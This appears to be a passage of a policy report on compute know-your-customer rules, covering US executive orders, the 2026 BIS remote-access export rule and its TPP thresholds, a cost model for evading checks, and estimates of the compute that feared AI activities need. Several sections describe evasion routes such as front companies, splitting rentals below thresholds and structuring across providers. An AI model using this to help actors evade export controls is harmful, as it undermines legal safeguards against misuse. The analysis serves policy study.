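# Which actors compute know-your-customer rules constrain: governments, companies, hackers and terrorists

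## What compute KYC requires, and of whom

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute require companies that supply computing power to establish who their customers are and, in some schemes, who owns those customers. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Much of it is for rent: a customer can use chips in a distant data center over a network and pay by the hour. Once a supplier has identified its customers, it can turn some away, and a government can license or monitor others. The idea comes from banking. The United States has developed it furthest, and since 19 November 2026 a US export rule has required sellers of advanced chips to inquire into the customers of the foreign data centers they supply.

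### Training, running and renting

A developer trains a model by passing data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time so that the output improves. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of data, for instance to make a general model better at legal drafting or at writing malicious code. It usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original run. Running a finished model takes little compute per answer, but a service with millions of users needs a great many chips.

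Someone who wants chips can buy them or rent them. A buyer needs the hardware delivered, which means dealing with export controls and customs officers, or with smugglers. A renter goes to a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power from its own data centers. US rules call this service Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), and they call using someone else's chips over a network "remote access". KYC checks happen when a provider rents out compute. An organisation that runs its own chips has no supplier who could question it once the sale is over.

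Not everyone who wants AI needs chips in bulk. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or fine-tune it on suitable hardware, which may be a desktop computer if the model is small enough. Customers of a hosted model send their questions to servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, so they hold neither chips nor parameters. The host may run its own identity checks, but rules about renting chips do not normally cover these customers.

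Banks have practised KYC for decades. A US bank that opens an account for a person has to record a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the person's identity. For a company, it generally also identifies anyone who owns 25 percent or more and someone who controls the business. The bank then learns what activity is normal for the customer, monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Compute KYC copies the identity and ownership checks. Monitoring is harder to copy because a bank has to see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment in order to make it, while a compute provider can rent out a thousand chips without knowing what they calculate.

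### The US rules from 2021 to early 2026

Compute KYC in the United States began as a measure against hackers. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, addressed foreign intruders who rent servers from American cloud companies, attack American targets from them, and move to new servers before investigators can obtain records by legal process. Foreign resellers of cloud accounts made these intruders even harder to trace. The order directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also provided for bans or conditions on accounts from foreign persons or places with a record of abuse. A minimum compute threshold would have defeated the order's purpose, because one cheap server is enough to launch an intrusion.

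President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 addressed a different concern, that a foreign customer might rent enough American compute to train a dangerous AI model. It required the Commerce Department to make providers report such training runs. The provisional threshold was 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

Commerce's January 2024 proposal combined the two tasks. It would have required each US provider to run a written customer identification program. The provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identified the beneficial owners of company accounts. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

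Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The revocation did not affect Order 13984, so the identification half of the proposal still has its original basis. But Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. If so, US providers have no general duty to identify the foreign customers of their domestic data centers, five years after a president first asked for one.

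KYC returned in January 2026 as a condition of sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, opened a route for Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and similarly powerful chips. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and a requirement that an independent laboratory check every shipment. The buyer must also run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties, including those that other US end-use rules already bar, from using the chips remotely.

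So a Chinese company screens its own, perhaps largely Chinese, customers on behalf of the US government. BIS has few ways to inspect those checks, and its main leverage over the company is that the company may want another shipment.

### The remote-access rule, step by step

The H200 rule dealt with chips inside China, but there was a larger gap in US controls outside the country. Those controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, yet the companies could apparently rent time on the same chips lawfully in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there came to serve Chinese demand.

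BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Interim final rules take effect on publication, and the agency collects comments afterwards, in this case for 60 days. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to prevent circumvention through data centers in third countries. It also described the rule, unusually, as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In a client alert, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale treats this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule.

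The core requirement is in section 744.24, a new section of the Export Administration Regulations. A party needs a BIS license to export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center, anywhere abroad, that provides or will provide more than 12 million units of computing capacity to embargoed-country companies. In this report, these are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

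The unit is total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 times 8 gives its rating of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review works out how many chips it takes to cross the line:

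| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A cluster of that size can train a capable model, though nothing near the largest. The threshold is lower than that of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and has now formally rescinded it. Because the new threshold is fixed in TPP, each new generation of hardware reaches it with fewer chips. It also measures capacity regardless of duration, so as the trigger is worded, 800 H100s for a week exceed it while 700 for a whole year do not.

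Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. If the data center plans to rent 400 of them, or about 6.3 million TPP, to the subsidiary of a Chinese company, section 744.24 doesn't require a license. If it plans to rent the subsidiary 800, or 12.7 million TPP, a license is required. Renting 400 chips to each of two Chinese customers would probably require one too, because according to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that the covered companies receive at the data center.

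The count also runs across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole, even if their only link is digital. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one pool of chips between Norway and Finland. But on this wording, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centers and remain under the threshold at every one. BIS could still use its power under the rule to tell a particular exporter that it needs a license.

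The KYC duty arises from the word "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacks knowledge, the server maker is expected to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control of any customer by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This inquiry is wider than the license trigger, which is based on headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) infers that BIS intends "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership.

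If the Norwegian company refuses to answer, or cannot, that counts as a red flag, and the seller is presumed to know of the prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because sellers would otherwise do best to ask nothing. It also means that a data center that protects its customers' anonymity risks being unable to buy chips.

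The duties continue after delivery. When a shipment needs no license, the seller must tell the recipient that a later switch to the restricted use will need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS treats such a switch as a "transfer (in-country)". If our data center starts with Norwegian customers and two years later rents 800 chips to the Chinese subsidiary, the data center needs the license, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centers run by US companies are not exempt.

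The control also covers access through intermediaries. The trigger includes access provided "to or for" embargoed-country companies, and Holland & Knight report that BIS extends it to customers from other countries who train models for such companies or provide models to them. Read broadly, this could include a Singaporean developer that serves a hosted model to Chinese businesses from rented chips in Malaysia. It is not obvious how much of the developer's capacity would count towards the 12 million. Compute used only to rank or recommend products and content, as on a shopping site or video app, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

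Data centers that already provided "significant" compute to embargoed-country companies before publication must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Morrison Foerster quotes the stated penalty, that a data center without a license may "face future export restrictions". That may be enough to make operators that want to expand apply for one.

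An older control, section 744.23(a)(3), also applies. Since October 2023 it has required a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies had commonly read this as a control on chips going to such an entity. BIS now reads it to include chips going to a data center where the entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. Because this test measures the entity's share of compute rather than the quantity, it covers cases that section 744.24 misses. If our Norwegian data center owned 500 H100s and rented 400 to the Chinese subsidiary, the data center would be below 12 million TPP, but the subsidiary would have 80 percent of the compute. BIS adds that the control always had this meaning and that companies in violation should disclose it voluntarily. Morrison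 Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever rents them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users.

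### Whom the US rules leave out

BIS justified the rule by citing the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Terrorists and criminals could contribute to the first two dangers, but the rule selects customers by headquarters and ownership, not by what they have done or intend to do. It does not cover a terrorist cell in Belgium, and it covers a ransomware gang that rents through an Estonian front company only if someone traces the ownership back to Russia.

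A company from an embargoed country needs no license to rent below the threshold, provided it is not the majority user. The data center must still identify the company, because otherwise nobody could show that the total stays under 12 million. The rule therefore makes data centers collect information about more customers than it restricts, but it does not require them to check that information for signs of crime.

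The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover compute rented from a facility in the United States. A "transfer (in-country)" means a change within a foreign country, and the diligence note in section 744.24 refers to the "foreign data center". Under this rule, a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia unless someone obtains a license could rent them in Virginia without one. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify that customer. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve persons on the government's lists, including designated terrorist organisations, but it does not require identity checks for cloud accounts, so a provider can break it without knowing whom it served.

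### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, meaning goods, software and technology. When a customer in Shanghai remotely uses a chip in Oslo, the chip stays in Oslo. BIS used to conclude that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes that guidance and describes the new rule as a significant exception to it.

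BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the missing power. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the export regulations. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had not become law when BIS released the rule in mid-November, and if the outgoing Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Because BIS supported the bill and then released the rule without it, there is a question about whether BIS had the power to do so.

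The export regulations, however, have long defined an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use as well as a change of hands. A data center that switches from Norwegian customers to Chinese ones has arguably changed the end use of its chips. This argument is weakest for a data center that has served Chinese customers since it opened, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. That may explain why the 90-day provision, which covers exactly these data centers, is the one for which WilmerHale could find no operative prohibition. The duty on chip sellers looks much safer legally, because a sale abroad is an export on any reading and BIS can attach conditions to it.

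Besides settling this dispute, the bill could in principle let BIS regulate remote access by a foreign customer of a data center in Virginia, because chips inside the United States are also subject to the export regulations. BIS would still have to write a rule to use that power.

### Duties in other countries

Few comparable duties exist elsewhere, and they were not written with AI chips in mind. The European Union's AI Act regulates those who develop and deploy AI systems, but it does not require those who rent out the hardware to identify their customers. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify the real identity of users of many services, and the large Chinese cloud companies apply real-name checks to their accounts.

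India's rules come closest to what Order 13984 was meant to achieve. In April 2022 its national computer emergency agency, CERT-In, directed data centers and providers of cloud services, virtual servers and virtual private networks to keep customer records for at least five years. The records include each customer's validated name, address and contact details, assigned internet addresses, reason for hiring the service and ownership pattern. The directions apply to customers of any nationality and set no minimum quantity of compute, so on paper they cover a person renting a single server, whom the American remote-access rule does not cover. They are meant to help investigators after an attack and do not require providers to refuse any class of customer.

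## How to test whether KYC constrains an actor

A KYC rule can cover every provider in a country and still leave a particular actor untouched. A government with its own data center has no provider to identify it, and neither does a fraudster who runs a small model on a laptop. KYC *binds* an actor when it makes the actor pay more, wait longer, work at a smaller scale or give up. Whether it does so depends on the actor's plans and alternatives as much as on the text of the rule. Five questions, taken in order, bring these out:

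1. What does the actor want to do, and how much compute does it take?
2. Can it do this on chips that it owns or can obtain?
3. If it must rent, do the rules cover its provider?
4. Would the provider's check reveal who it is?
5. What does refusal cost it, compared with its next-best route?

This order saves work because it rules out actors that need almost no compute, or already have plenty, before anyone has to read export regulations.

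### From the activity to the check

The test applies to each activity separately, so KYC may constrain one of an organisation's activities but not another. A military intelligence agency might need thousands of chips to train a large model but none to write convincing phishing emails. The best-known proposal for compute KYC, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would start checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Egan and Heim accept that this would miss activities that need little compute, and that some much smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They leave those models to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports.

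Chips that an actor "can obtain" include those it could buy lawfully, smuggle or borrow from a friendly institution. When an actor uses a chip it already owns for one job, that chip is unavailable for another. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, point out that a Chinese developer could therefore send its smaller jobs to American clouds and keep its chips at home for a big training run. A check with a high threshold would miss all of those small rentals, although together they might free up as many chips as the developer would otherwise have to rent for the big run. Heim and Egan therefore recommend that providers report every six months how much compute customers in each region have contracted for.

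An actor that must rent chips can look abroad, so the test is whether any provider outside the rules has enough for the job. Far more providers can handle a small job than a large one. Egan and Heim expected American rules to push customers who value privacy towards laxer places if other countries did not adopt similar rules. Some governments might even try to attract these customers, which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare with Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. The supply of chips in such places depends partly on where sellers may ship new ones. Holland & Knight list restrictions on shipments to the five countries for which the remote-access rule requires a license whoever rents the chips, and to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

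A provider covered by the rules still has to recognise the customer as one they target. An actor may lie about its identity, for example by renting through a front company. It may also tell the truth but not fit the criteria the provider checks, as with a Belgian terrorist under a rule about Chinese ownership. Or it may divide the work among providers so that each sees only a small customer. Bank customers similarly split their transactions when US banks had to report those above $10,000, and this practice, known as structuring, became a crime.

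Heim and colleagues doubt that structuring would work for the largest training runs. Suppose the threshold is just above the compute used for today's biggest models. The next generation typically takes about ten times as much, so a developer would have to split its run across more than ten providers, each with a large number of chips, and coordinate them without anyone noticing. Their argument seems right for a run ten times the threshold, but it doesn't show that structuring would fail for a run only twice the threshold, which needs at most three providers.

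### What refusal costs

Suppose an actor would rent compute if nobody checked, and the rules require providers to refuse it. Four quantities determine what happens next:

- R is the price of ordinary rental.
- S is the cost of the cheapest route that avoids checked providers, such as smuggled chips or a provider in a country without rules.
- D is the cost of renting from a checked provider under a false identity, including the expected loss if the provider finds out.
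- V is what the activity is worth to the actor.

The actor goes ahead if min(S, D), the cheaper of the two ways round the check, is at most V. KYC then costs it

min(S, D, V) − R,

or nothing if S is at most R, because in that case the actor had no reason to rent from a checked provider in the first place. V appears in the formula to cover the actor that gives up. Such an actor loses V − R, the gain it would have made from ordinary rental. The formula assumes that V is at least R, since otherwise the activity was not worth its price even without a check.

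Here is an invented example. An actor needs 100,000 GPU-hours, meaning 100,000 hours of work by a single chip, and the market price is $2.50 an hour, so R is $250,000. Avoiding checked providers would cost $600,000. A front company costs $50,000 to set up, and there is a 30% chance that the provider uncovers it, closes the account and keeps the rent. So:

D = $250,000 + $50,000 + 0.3 × $250,000 = $375,000.

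Using the front is the cheaper way to get around KYC. If the activity is worth more than $375,000 to the actor, the actor goes ahead and KYC costs it $125,000. If the activity is worth $300,000, the actor gives up and is $50,000 worse off than if it could have rented normally.

The figure for D is based on the actor losing one rental payment if discovered, as if it could then pay again and finish. If every new attempt instead needs a new front and runs the same risk, each attempt costs $300,000 and succeeds 70% of the time, so the expected cost is $300,000 / 0.7, or about $429,000. If providers caught half of the fronts, the expected cost would rise to $600,000, the same as the cost of avoiding checked providers altogether. Better checks than that would add nothing because the actor would switch to the other route, so KYC can never cost it more than S − R, here $350,000. To raise the cost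 further, a government would have to raise S, by catching smugglers or persuading other countries to adopt the same rules.

Heim and colleagues advise regulators to make a narrower comparison for customers who disguise what they are computing, asking whether evading the rules costs more than obeying them. A customer might run its chips inefficiently so that training looks like something else, but on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the waste could be prohibitively expensive. This comparison is sensible for a customer who stays with a checked provider, but S also matters for one who can leave.

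Nobody outside the organisation knows these numbers well, and V is especially hard to put in dollars for an army or a terrorist group. Often it is enough to know which route is cheapest and whether the actor could plausibly afford it. Expected costs also hide differences in what happens to people who are caught. A state agency that loses a front company loses some money, while a criminal may go to prison, so the same check can produce a much higher D for the criminal.

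### Delay and scale instead of money

The same reasoning applies when the constraint is measured in days. Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 3,000 Nvidia H100s in a Norwegian data center for 30 days. This is far above the 12 million TPP at which the remote-access rule requires a license, and suppose BIS would refuse one. The company could instead rent 750 H100s, just under the threshold, for 120 days. (Other customers must use at least half of the data center's compute, or the older majority-user control would apply.) It would use the same 2.16 million GPU-hours and, at the same hourly price, pay the same amount. The company would not have to lie or avoid providers that check their customers, but KYC and the license requirement would together delay it by 90 days.

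The formula applies to delay if each route's completion time replaces its price and the last useful date replaces V. Suppose smuggled chips would take 200 days to arrive and do the job, and using a convincing front company would take 150. The company's best choice is then the slow, lawful rental, which takes 120 days. A company that needs its model within 100 days gives up, while one that can wait half a year is barely affected. A delay that ruins a start-up racing a competitor may matter little to a weapons program that plans decades ahead.

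The company could also keep its 30 days and accept a quarter of the compute. A service that answers customers' questions could then serve roughly a quarter of the customers. For training, the loss may be smaller. Heim and colleagues cite research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used in training, to argue that substantial gains require exponentially more compute. The same relationship implies that cutting compute to a quarter reduces performance by much less than three quarters. That loss could still ruin a company that sells the best model on the market, but it would matter little to someone who only needs a competent one.

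Egan and Heim expected that few customers could shrink their plans this way, because most would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. But they were considering a threshold for the most expensive models in the world. The American threshold of 12 million TPP is much lower, and probably many more companies are close enough to it that they could practically rent a little less, or rent for a little longer.

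### Why rented compute is easier to control than sold chips

The case for controlling compute providers rests on what a provider can do after it signs a customer. Heim and Egan compare exported chips with rented compute in four respects. A government can limit which countries receive either, but someone may redistribute a chip once it has arrived. A chip seller knows its first buyer, while a provider can keep verifying its customer for as long as the rental lasts. The seller cannot see how the chips are used after the sale, whereas a provider at least sees how many chip-hours each customer uses, because it bills for them. A provider can also reduce or end access when circumstances change, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

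Egan and Heim add that export controls have to be blunt. A few advanced chips in China are no strategic concern, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a cluster that the US government doesn't know about. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, so the provider can allow small uses and refuse large ones. For this reason, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They wanted to let most of these customers rent chips, monitor the largest, and bar only organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a license to receive American exports. They feared a ban would take business from American providers and give China another reason to build its own capacity.

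The comparison of chips and rentals has held up reasonably well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that chip export controls do not in themselves verify end use, detect diversion through third countries or stop access through the cloud. The remote-access rule has since added legal duties that apply to chips after delivery. These duties narrow the gap in law, but BIS still has to find out about a violation and punish it, whereas a provider can simply close the account. The rule also departs from what Egan and Heim recommended, since its license requirement covers large customers from all the embargoed countries, whether or not they are on the Entity List.

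All these advantages disappear when the actor doesn't rent its compute. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might monitor and record their own internal use, though the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Heim and colleagues point out that the developer and the provider are the same company in this case, and that it gains if it reports falsely. They suggest inspections by the regulator, whistleblower schemes and possibly licenses for compute providers. The US government could make an American company accept these measures, but not the Chinese army.

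Customers who can be cut off at any moment have a reason not to depend on rented compute. A company that expects trouble in two years may start buying chips now, even at a premium, and its S will then have fallen by the time the government acts. Egan and Heim's preference for light restrictions partly addresses this, because customers who can rent cheaply and reliably have less reason to build. But light restrictions only preserve the power to refuse customers later, and that power starts to weaken once the government uses it or is expected to.

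### The check and the prohibition behind it

An identity check establishes who the customer is, while a prohibition forbids the provider to serve certain customers, either at all or without a license. Much writing on compute KYC attributes the effects of prohibitions to identity checks. Either can exist without the other. India's rules for data centers require records but do not bar any class of customer, while American sanctions law bars some customers without requiring cloud companies to check identities.

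The remote-access rule has both parts, a license requirement and checks on the data center's customers. The chip seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Egan and Heim also kept the two parts separate. They asked Commerce for a KYC scheme and, in another recommendation, for a change to the export rules that would bar sales of above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. Heim and colleagues insist on a similar separation between verification and enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of intelligence from a law enforcement agency, even though its own check found nothing wrong. Or the check might uncover a violation that leads to a fine but lets the customer keep its chips.

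Other proposals combine two separate conditions: verifying a user's identity and approving the user. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would reserve the compute needed for the most advanced models for "verified and approved users". A Chinese military laboratory could verify its identity with genuine papers, so it would lose access only if someone decided not to approve it.

In the invented example, the actor pays the extra $125,000 only when it faces both a check and a prohibition. With only a check, it rents in its own name for $250,000, and with only a prohibition, it pays the same amount under any name it likes. Either part can sometimes constrain an actor on its own, however. A large company may obey a prohibition that nobody checks, because it fears a lawsuit or a leak. A ransomware gang may avoid a provider that merely keeps records, because the police could ask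 for them later.

One useful test is to imagine that the actor gives its real name and a valid credit card, and to ask what the provider would then have to do. An argument that goes from "the provider will know who the customer is" to "the customer will not get the chips" is missing a step unless it names the rule that obliges the provider to refuse.

### Whose chips, and whose model

Another common error is to treat a country's chips as if every actor in the country could use them. Writers often do this when they discuss what "China" or "Russia" can do, although the actor in question is a start-up or a gang. Particular companies and agencies hold the chips in a national total. A small laboratory in Shanghai can use a large Chinese cloud company's chips only by renting them, and a criminal group in Moscow can use a state institute's chips only if someone there gives it access. Conversely,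 a country may be short of chips while its army has enough, because the government can give the army priority. Analysts therefore have to estimate S for the actor itself, even when the only published figures are national.

Estimates of S also have to allow for mistakes by chip sellers. Many actors would need a front company to buy hardware, as they would to rent it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends closer checks by exporters but warns that automated screening can miss skilled buyers behind complex corporate structures when its data are incomplete or out of date. A front that can deceive a cloud company might also deceive a chip seller, which makes S and D less independent than the formula implies.

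Hosted models are easy to overlook because their customers never rent a chip. Heim and colleagues explicitly exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. Someone who overlooks these services may calculate how many chips it takes to run a model and wrongly conclude that a user would have to rent that many. A group that wants help with phishing emails can buy a subscription instead, so its S is the price of the subscription plus the effort of getting round the host's safeguards. When S is below R, as it often is by a wide margin, compute KYC imposes no burden on the group.

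The host may refuse the request or close the account, and it might not let customers retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An actor that needs a modified model must then get an open-weight one and find chips to run it on, and the five questions apply to those chips. Compute KYC can also affect users indirectly. If a compute provider has to refuse the host, the host's customers lose the service too, even if they need little compute themselves.

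## How much compute the feared activities need

The activities people fear from AI need very different amounts of compute. Training one of the largest models of 2025 probably took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning a capable open-weight model can take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 25 million times less.

### From FLOP to dollars

Dividing an H100's rating of 15,832 TPP by 16 gives its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. No training run sustains that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the peak, typical of a well-run project, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

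Training runs by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provide a check on this figure. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the later DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in all, which converts to 2.9 million GPU-hours, so the conversion seems about right.

Rental prices are less certain. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, cites the data company Silicon Data's prices of nearly $3 an hour for an H100, up from just under $2 in January, and $5.50 to $5.80 for a B200. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari 2026), a guide on the website of the compute marketplace Akash, lists H100s at $2 to $12 an hour, with most single chips between $2 and $7. Data companies also disagree about how much B200 rents have risen since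 January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 120 percent rise, using figures from the data company Ornn, while Silicon Data's figures imply less than 20 percent. The calculations below use $3 for an H100-hour, which could easily be a third too high or too low for a particular customer.

Money does not always secure chips, either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent GPUs from cloud companies as demand for AI services jumped. In China, SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip H100 server, above the highest listed price of 87,000, and still found none. Such a shortage hurts honest customers too. It probably also reduces the revenue providers lose by turning away doubtful customers, since they can soon find others.

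Buying a server is a poor alternative to renting one for a single project. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives a purchase price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, based on a single quote, and a rent of 85,000 yuan a month. Three months' rent is 7.5 percent of the purchase price.

### The activities from largest to smallest

The table applies these conversions. Training a model from scratch is spread over 90 days.

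| Activity | Compute | Chips | Rental cost | Is consumer hardware enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 6.6 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP (46 to 350 million H100-hours) | 21,000 to 160,000 H100s | $140 million to $1.1 billion | No |
| Train a mid-sized model | 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (2.9 to 4.1 million H100-hours) | 1,400 to 1,900 H100s | $9 to 12 million | No |
| Train a large biological model | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP (1.6 million H100-hours) | about 730 H100s | $4.7 million | No |
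| Run 1,000 AI agents for a month | 14,000 to 144,000 H100-hours | 20 to 200 H100s | $43,000 to $430,000 | No |
| Run a very large open-weight model for one user, 100 hours | 400 B200-hours | 4 B200s | $2,300 | Slowly, with enough memory |
| Adapt a small biological model | 4 × 10^19 FLOP (30 H100-hours) | 1 to 8 H100s | $90 | Probably |
| Fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10^19 FLOP (13 H100-hours) | 1 to 8 H100s | $40 | Yes, in a few days |

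The frontier row runs from Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 to its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch labels both estimates speculative and has no figure for most of the leading models of 2026, so the top of the range may already be too low. The mid-sized row runs from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, falls between them. These costs cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff and for experiments and failed attempts, which may use more compute than the final run.

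The table's figures for the biological models and the fine-tuning use the standard approximation that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each unit of data, usually a word fragment called a token. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, is one of the largest biological models. It analyzes and generates DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training therefore took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of what DeepSeek-V3.2 used. But anyone can download Evo 2, so a malicious actor has little reason to train a similar model from scratch. Arc trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the greater worry is that someone might add that data through further training. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on another billion letters takes about 30 H100-hours. Getting suitable data and knowing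 what to do with the result would probably be much harder than paying $90 for the compute.

The fine-tuning row assumes a model of 32 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new data, but much less data can be enough. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions made s1-32B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on 1,000 worked examples. They reported that this took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $20 at the price used here. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, the original model correctly answered 47 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, and s1-32B about 60 percent. Memory is usually a greater obstacle than FLOP. Adjusting every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model takes several hundred gigabytes of memory, roughly a full eight-chip server. Compressing the model and training only a small set of added parameters reduces this to what a good gaming card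 has.

Memory also explains why running a large model for one person costs so much. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly 600 gigabytes even when compressed and can fit on four B200s. The model uses only about 32 billion of those parameters for each token, so the four chips could serve many people at once, which lets a hosted service charge each of them little. Someone who runs the model alone for privacy pays for the capacity they don't use. A user content with gpt-oss-120b needs only one H100, at $3 an hour.

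The estimate for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, is the roughest in the table. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had produced 168 billion tokens in a day on about 1,800 H800s, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens a second. That is about 50 simultaneous answers per chip. Agents usually keep much more text in memory than chat users do, so the table assumes 5 to 50 agents per chip. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the number of workers falls by a factor of around 500 if each is assumed to need as much computation as a human brain, put at 10^15 FLOP a second. According to a one-line summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

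### What 12 million TPP can train

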